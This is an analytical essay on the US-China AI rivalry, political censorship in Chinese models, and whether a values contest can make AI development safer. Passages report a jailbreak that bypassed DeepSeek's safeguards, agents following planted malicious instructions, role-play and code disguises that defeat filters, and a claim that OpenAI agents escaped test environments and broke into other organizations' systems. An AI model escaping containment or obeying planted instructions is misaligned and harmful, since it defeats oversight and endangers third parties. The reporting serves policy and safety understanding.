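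Models answer opinion surveys inconsistently, so Buyl and colleagues used a less direct method. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Then, in a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that wrote it and asked how positive the description was.

| Test | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu: refusals, in Chinese | 10% to 60% | 0% to 2.8% |
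| Pan and Xu: completely inaccurate answers, in Chinese | 8% to 22% | 6% to 10% |
| Buyl and colleagues: figures they described more favorably (Chinese models in Chinese, American models in English) | Mostly Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders | Mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists |
| CAISI: Kimi K2 Thinking's agreement with Party talking points | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | – |

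Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI tested it on a larger set of questions than it used for V3.1, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

Newer Chinese models refuse fewer political questions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov 2026), published in October 2026 by the testing company Vals AI, reports results from hundreds of questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the government's positions instead. We would expect this shift from a standard that penalizes developers for refusals. A researcher who counted only refusals could mistake it for a loosening of political control.

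Ozerov also found exceptions in both directions. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and it described the evidence. OpenAI's newest image model was among the models that sometimes used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

### Language, training data and filters

A slanted answer doesn't prove that anyone intended the slant. Even with American models, the slant depends on the language of the question. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a Nature paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, traces part of this effect to training data. The researchers searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a large public collection of web text, and found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or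 institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

To test the effect of such material, they used it to further train Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer in Chinese than the original did nearly 80% of the time. They also had nine people compare commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. The reviewers judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons.

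A chatbot built in California can repeat the Chinese Communist Party's line even if neither its developer nor the Chinese government deliberately put it there. The researchers suspected that ordinary training, not deliberate manipulation, caused this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda*, but they worried that governments might now try to exploit the effect. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on 2026 models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English.

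Training data can't explain all of the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu found that refusals depended much more on where a model came from than on the language of the question. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which wouldn't happen if the Chinese models were simply less capable. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. These results suggest deliberate tuning, though ChatGLM's university origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish cause.

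A company's chat service can also add filters that the model lacks. Users of DeepSeek's app have watched it write an answer about a forbidden subject and then delete it. Someone who downloads the model's weights doesn't get that filter, so a test of the app exaggerates how much censorship DeepSeek exports. Censorship trained into the weights is harder to remove, but customers can reduce it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen models lean less towards Beijing, though the original slant sometimes returns.

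Smaller details of a test also change the score. In Ozerov's tests, Chinese models generally became less favorable to Beijing when told that a US company was using them, or when run inside software for coding agents. When models had to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models reasoned more often about what answer the tester expected.

Chinese companies seem to be meeting the censor's demands at home and softening their models for customers abroad. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far fewer talking points in English than in Chinese, and with hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. If Beijing were using models to persuade foreigners, we would expect the slant to be strong in those languages. Buyl and colleagues found a similar pattern across companies. Baidu's model, aimed at the Chinese market, was more supportive of China and Russia than other Chinese models, while Alibaba's,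 which has many foreign users, was more supportive of the United States and Europe.

DeepSeek is the main exception. Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages and used phrases from state media in its English answers. This slant could still be a side effect of domestic rules, since DeepSeek releases the same weights everywhere.

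### Does political testing crowd out safety testing?

The Chinese test of political conformity is too small to damage safety by using up time and staff that developers need for testing more dangerous behavior. A developer can run its 2,000 questions automatically in a few hours, while training a large model takes months. The test could still damage safety by taking up regulators' attention, which is scarcer. If inspectors judge a company mainly by its model's answers about Tiananmen Square, the company has less reason to find out whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

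CAISI's tests of DeepSeek give some support to this worry. DeepSeek had trained its R1-0528 model to avoid forbidden political topics but had not made it reliably refuse criminal requests. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

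But R1-0528 was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, and CAISI later called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. If censorship reduced security, we would expect the most censored model to be the least secure. Three models from one company are too few to settle the question, and DeepSeek may have had less money for safety than its American rivals.

Developers can also use the same methods to block political and dangerous requests. A filter that recognizes questions about Tibet works much like one that recognizes questions about nerve gas. In September 2025 Huawei presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that it had retrained with Zhejiang University to resist both political and criminal requests. Reuters reported Huawei's claim that the model blocked nearly all of these requests when users made them directly, while reducing performance by less than 1%. When users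 disguised the requests through role-play or code, the share blocked fell to 40%. Such a model might pass a test made up of direct questions and still help a determined criminal.

The most worrying evidence suggests that political training damages a model in areas nobody thought to test. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 produced code with serious security flaws in 19% of ordinary programming tasks. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, sometimes after planning the whole program. CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model, so the app's filters didn't cause these results.

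CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage was unlikely. It suggested that training a model to react negatively to certain subjects might have made the model's work on those subjects generally worse. Nobody has confirmed this, and other irrelevant details in a request might also lower the quality of the code. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, training models to conform politically is a safety problem for foreign users even when they never ask about politics.

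### What "safety" comes to mean

The Chinese word *anquan* can refer to both political control and accident prevention. CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a translation of a draft standard, explains that the word means both "safety" and "security". The translator mostly chose "safety" because the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. The standard contains political rules alongside rules that Western regulators would recognize. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the 2023 draft, mentions algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, as well as instructions for answering questions about Chinese history.

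A company that advertises a "safe" Chinese model may therefore mean that the model won't embarrass the government. But a governance framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 also discusses other safety risks, including loss of human control over AI and its misuse for biological and nuclear weapons. The framework doesn't bind companies in the way the content rules do, though.

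American officials have also changed what counts as safety for political reasons. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" from its instructions to outside research partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". That June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security for too long. CAISI now tests models for Chinese Communist Party talking points as well as for hacking and other dangerous abilities.

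Rivalry with China explains why CAISI counts Chinese talking points, but the attack on "ideological bias" came from an argument between Republicans and Democrats.

### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. When the investigation began in April, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) accused two of the companies of building their products on "Chinese Communist AI models".

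The finished report is mostly about dependence and security. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to cheap Huawei equipment. American phone companies installed that equipment despite early warnings, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. The committee also warns that a company that adopts a Chinese model brings in the priorities and assumptions of the model's developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". But the same warning would apply, with less force, to a model from any country that might cut off supplies.

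The committees' strongest evidence on safety has little to do with values. According to them, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. An open-weight model from a democracy with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal.

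The chairmen also describe China's own strategy in commercial terms. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreign customers would struggle to leave. A government could want that for profit or political leverage without caring how chatbots describe socialism to Americans.

Customers don't seem to care much about a model's values either. In a July letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accepted that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customize. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and others have competed well abroad, although observers once expected censorship to keep them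 from succeeding there. A company that uses a model to sort support tickets rarely needs it to discuss the Communist Party.

The committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a similar bill from September that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. If Congress treats every Chinese open-weight model as a gain for authoritarianism, American developers will be under pressure to release powerful open-weight models of their own, which they couldn't take back. That pressure may be a more direct danger to safety than the politics embedded in models.

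OpenAI's experience suggests that this pressure doesn't have to lead to a careless release. When the company published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Sam Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an open American stack "based on democratic values". A month earlier, he had postponed the release to run more safety tests. OpenAI also retrained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the original only after concluding that the retrained copy still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

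### Countries that want their own models

Many governments would prefer to import neither country's values. In 2022 the African Union declared that Africans should set out their own philosophy, ethics and policies for AI (Turbov, 2026, *Beyond the AI arms race*). Switzerland has funded an open model, Apertus, and India is funding several national models. Buyl and colleagues found that a model's politics tend to resemble those of the place where it was made, and they expect this finding to encourage such projects.

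Even these projects usually depend on foreign chips or models, as AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) points out. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI program released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. It had based earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Singapore has close military ties with the United States, so it evidently didn't choose a base model by its maker's politics. A government that builds this way can add its own languages and laws, but it inherits any hidden weaknesses in the original model.

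Some of these projects embed values openly. The developers of Teuken, a German model, designed it to reflect European values better than models trained mostly on English text. In Buyl and colleagues' tests, its answers differed from the other models' when it was prompted in French or Spanish. The developers wanted a model that suited Europeans, and that goal didn't depend on seeing AI as a struggle between democracy and dictatorship.

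### Cause or excuse?

The Chinese requirements are older than the AI race. The Party adopted its list of core values in 2012 and imposed similar rules on websites and recommendation algorithms before ChatGPT was released. The American procurement order grew out of a domestic argument over diversity programs. In both countries, politicians demanded from AI what they were already demanding from newspapers, universities or government offices. Neither government has published a rule requiring exported models to carry its politics in response to the rival's values.

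Chinese leaders used censorship to defend the Party's control at home, which didn't require changing what foreigners read. The best objection is that censorship was never purely domestic, because the leaders also saw a contest of values, which helped them justify it. In 2013 an internal Party directive, Document No. 9, warned officials against "Western constitutional democracy" and universal values, and described them as weapons that foreign forces used against the Party.

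The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese systems can embed Party ideology abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The studies of language and training data support this. If nobody has to act, though, the values frame isn't the cause, and milder speeches in Washington or Beijing wouldn't remove the slant. Companies and officials mainly use the frame to sell their own models and condemn the other side's. It also gives American developers another reason to compete in open-weight models.

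According to the House committees' report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models. That is hard to reconcile with a Chinese campaign to spread values through AI, because a government with that as its main aim would want as many foreigners as possible to use those models.

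## Can a contest of values make AI development safer?

Advocates of the values frame think it can make AI development safer, because a democracy that is far enough ahead has time to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the most dangerous period to begin when AI systems start improving themselves rapidly, and he thinks developers may then need to pause for about six months to make sure they can trust and control the systems. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly keep racing.

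Aschenbrenner would rather rely on a lead than on a treaty. He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever, so each side would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that democracies gain such a lead through an "entente", a coalition that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to build military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy, much as Atoms for Peace shared nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to give up competing and accept the same bargain. Aschenbrenner would also offer China a deal, but only once the United States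 was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

For a lead to make AI safer, four things have to be true:

1. The democracies are ahead.
2. Their lead lasts into the dangerous period.
3. They spend it on safety.
4. The rival doesn't attack or catch up while they do.

A careful dictatorship with a long lead could slow down too. The leading country's political system matters mainly if democracies are more likely to use a lead to work on safety. They may be, because journalists, courts and voters can push an elected government to act on a danger, and most American voters say in polls that they want strict AI rules. But Britain also had a free press, courts and elections when it built and ran the Windscale reactors, one of which caught fire in 1957.

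### How long is the lead?

The United States is slightly ahead of China. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. American companies keep some stronger models private, so the real gap could be larger. Even so, these estimates are much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years, and the six-month pause he has in mind would use up most or all of the lead.

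The American lead may be better measured in computing power than in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that China would need years to catch up. A leading American laboratory may have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power, this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety work and running its products.

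If the real lead is in computing power, the values frame has an advantage over the dominance frame, because it gives people a reason to keep chips from China instead of selling them. Withholding chips would help preserve the lead that makes it possible to slow down without falling behind, although fear of China's military would give people the same reason to withhold them.

A lead in computing power is worth less if China can copy American models. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as Chinese developers can steal a model's parameters or train their own models on its answers. Slower development could help by giving companies time to improve their security.

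Some researchers think even a secure lead would be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States pause first to show that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

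### Have the leaders spent it?

Leading developers have given up a little of their lead for safety. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in spring 2026. According to Parrack, OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release in a year when its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument than Anthropic's decision, because he hoped a leader would slow down before something went wrong.

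Anthropic made a more deliberate commitment in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland estimated how much each would delay two milestones if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress:

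| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the longer waiting period would provide less time than Aschenbrenner's six-month pause. A six-week delay to one training run, while other research continued, would provide only two or three days.

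Companies may be spending so little on safety because the United States as a whole leads China, but each company has American competitors close behind it. A company that moved two thirds of its computing power into safety could fall behind those competitors within months, however far back China was. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped a safety commitment in February 2026. This is why Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which he says will need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

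Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government will make safety an important goal. They object that Aschenbrenner assumed it would, whereas the Trump administration has pursued dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies partly answers this objection. Amodei would go further and let the government block releases and internal training that put the public at unacceptable risk. Until Congress passes a law like this, using the lead to work on safety depends largely on each company's willingness to fall behind the others.

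### What would China do in the meantime?

The lead has to be large enough to make Beijing accept American terms without frightening it into attacking first. Rendall and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely for now, because political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But a government might take the risk if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more dangerous. Aschenbrenner also worries about an attack, and his deal is partly meant to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage American AI.

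Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be able to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that no country could test such an attack realistically and that the defender could use decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, China's nuclear arsenal would still protect it from a rival with a lead in AI, so China has less reason to attack but also less reason to accept safety rules it doesn't like. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if the strike was impossible.

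Slowing down has risks too. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI, when each country has to guess what the other can do. A leading country that slows down to work on safety makes that period longer, although it could use some of the time to show its rival what it is doing.

The values frame creates its own problem for the deal. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but Amodei hopes AI will help dissidents around the world undermine repressive governments, using tools that dictators can't block. A Chinese official who read both essays would have good reason to doubt the promise. An American government that objected only to China's missiles could offer noninterference more convincingly.

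Critics such as Rendall and colleagues also think that talk of a race could create the rival the plan is meant to beat. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, argues that Aschenbrenner's story makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Aschenbrenner agrees that China's leaders had not yet grasped AGI's importance in 2024, but he expects rapid progress and trillion-dollar investments to convince them whatever Americans say. That is plausible, and it makes the rhetoric matter less, but a race for military superiority could still do harm because China's leaders would notice the race too.

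Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also questions the assumption that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and energy supplies. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead gives the United States time to stop and make sure it keeps control. This works only if the leader does stop in time, and delays so far have lasted weeks.

### Segregated schools and foreign opinion

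Rivalry over values might also improve safety by making each side care what other countries think of it. The best-known example of something like this comes from civil rights. In December 1952, the US Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case in which Black families challenged segregated public schools. The department asked the Court to consider racial discrimination "in the context of the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny". It also quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who said that discrimination gave communists material for propaganda and made even friendly countries doubt America's commitment to democracy.

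In May 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The government's radio station, Voice of America, quickly broadcast the news abroad in dozens of languages. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the historian Mary Dudziak argues that concern for the country's image helped persuade American governments to support civil rights.

Foreign opinion mattered because the United States wanted allies in Asia and Africa, where most people weren't white. People there could easily learn how Americans treated Black people, since newspapers around the world reported it and American hotels and restaurants sometimes turned away dark-skinned foreign visitors. Framing the rivalry as a contest of values also made the criticism more damaging, because the United States was asking other countries to choose freedom. A government that promised only military protection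 could have dismissed such criticism.

The Cold War was only one cause of the ruling. Lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had spent years working toward it, and the Court's opinion doesn't mention foreign policy. Dudziak also shows that the rivalry hurt some campaigners. The government took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport after he criticized American racism abroad, and segregationists called civil rights activists communists.

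A distant audience may also be satisfied with a symbolic victory. Ten years after the ruling, about 98% of Black children in the former Confederate states still had no white classmates. An AI company or government competing for approval could likewise publish an impressive safety policy but change little inside the laboratory.

### The nuclear test halt of 1958

The superpowers competed more directly over safety in 1958. On March 31 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. American officials called the announcement propaganda, with good reason. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one and would look reckless if they went ahead.

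The United States went ahead with its tests, but the pressure to stop grew. Fallout from earlier tests had spread around the world, and in January the chemist Linus Pauling had taken a petition against testing, signed by thousands of scientists, to the United Nations. That summer, experts from both sides meeting in Geneva concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear explosions. On August 22 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year, starting October 31, if the Soviet Union also stopped. He told weapons officials that month that world opinion was in some ways more powerful than hydrogen bombs.

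The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn and carried out its last two tests before the pause in early November. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years. A gesture made partly for propaganda had helped produce a real safety measure, even though neither government trusted the other or had softened its view of the other's political system.

The audience's judgment mattered because fallout threatened people in countries outside the arms race. They also didn't have to rely on either government's claims about its testing, because instruments could detect large tests from far away. Stopping required little sacrifice at first, since all three countries had just tested heavily.

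The halt rested on separate promises, not a treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections. By the summer of 1961 the two superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin, and Khrushchev wanted to show strength. His military and weapons designers also had new bombs to test.

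The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, the day leaders of countries outside both alliances opened a conference in Belgrade. The superpowers had been competing for these leaders' approval, but Khrushchev evidently thought Berlin and the new weapons mattered more. The leaders criticized the resumption only mildly. The United States began underground tests two weeks later.

### What neutral language leaves out

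The moral argument for the values frame is that AI could do harm even if it works as its developers intend. Suppose a dictatorship builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its leaders want. The dictatorship has avoided accidents and kept control of the system, so it has succeeded by the usual measures of AI safety.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), explains why this success could be a disaster. Repressive governments need people to carry out their orders, and most people are only willing to be so cruel. AI could remove this restraint. A powerful system could also read a whole country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government. Aschenbrenner adds that a ruler with obedient robots for police and soldiers would have no reason to fear a coup or an uprising, so the dictatorship, unlike past ones, might never end.

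Aschenbrenner writes that he favors democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. His argument therefore doesn't depend on Americans already having the best values. On this view, an important similarity between permanent dictatorship and human extinction is that nobody could undo either.

If these fears are justified, describing AI competition as a fight over market share leaves out one of its largest risks. The Chinese government already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. High enmity in the race models might then be a reasonable judgment about a terrible outcome, but it would be just as dangerous.

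Treating only the rival's political system as a threat can hide dangers at home. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he ranks democratic governments second and also lists AI companies. He warns that an elected government could get around the usual safeguards because AI tools need so few people to operate them. He compares arming democracies with AI to relying on an immune system that might attack the body.

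People could keep most of the framing's moral content by naming the abuse instead of the country. A rule against using AI to track political opponents would apply equally in Washington, Beijing and Abu Dhabi. The type of government would still matter, because a court in a democracy might enforce the rule against its own government, while a court in a dictatorship probably wouldn't.

### Do rivals compete over AI safety today?

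Governments and companies are most likely to compete over safety when the people whose support they need care about it and can tell which competitors are safer. Outsiders could detect a nuclear test, but they can't easily tell whether an AI company tested its latest model properly. One way to change this is to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic promised to do so in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), as part of what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups.

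That looks like competition over safety, though OpenAI also had to answer for its own incidents. Both companies need the trust of customers, employees and American regulators, and would need it even if China were a democracy. So this is better evidence for the importance of reputation than for the values frame.

The American government has rarely used safety to win approval abroad. The clearest example of it doing so is CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than American ones. Publishing such results could push Chinese developers to make their models safer, though many foreign customers seem to care more about price and capability. President Trump's opposition to regulation also makes it hard to present strict safety rules as an American strength.

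China tries harder to look responsible, but its calls for human control of AI require little sacrifice, and foreigners can't check what its laboratories do. China could copy the Soviet announcement of 1958 by inviting foreign evaluators to test its most capable open-weight models before release. The US government might well call the offer propaganda, but it would then have to explain why foreigners couldn't test American models on the same terms.
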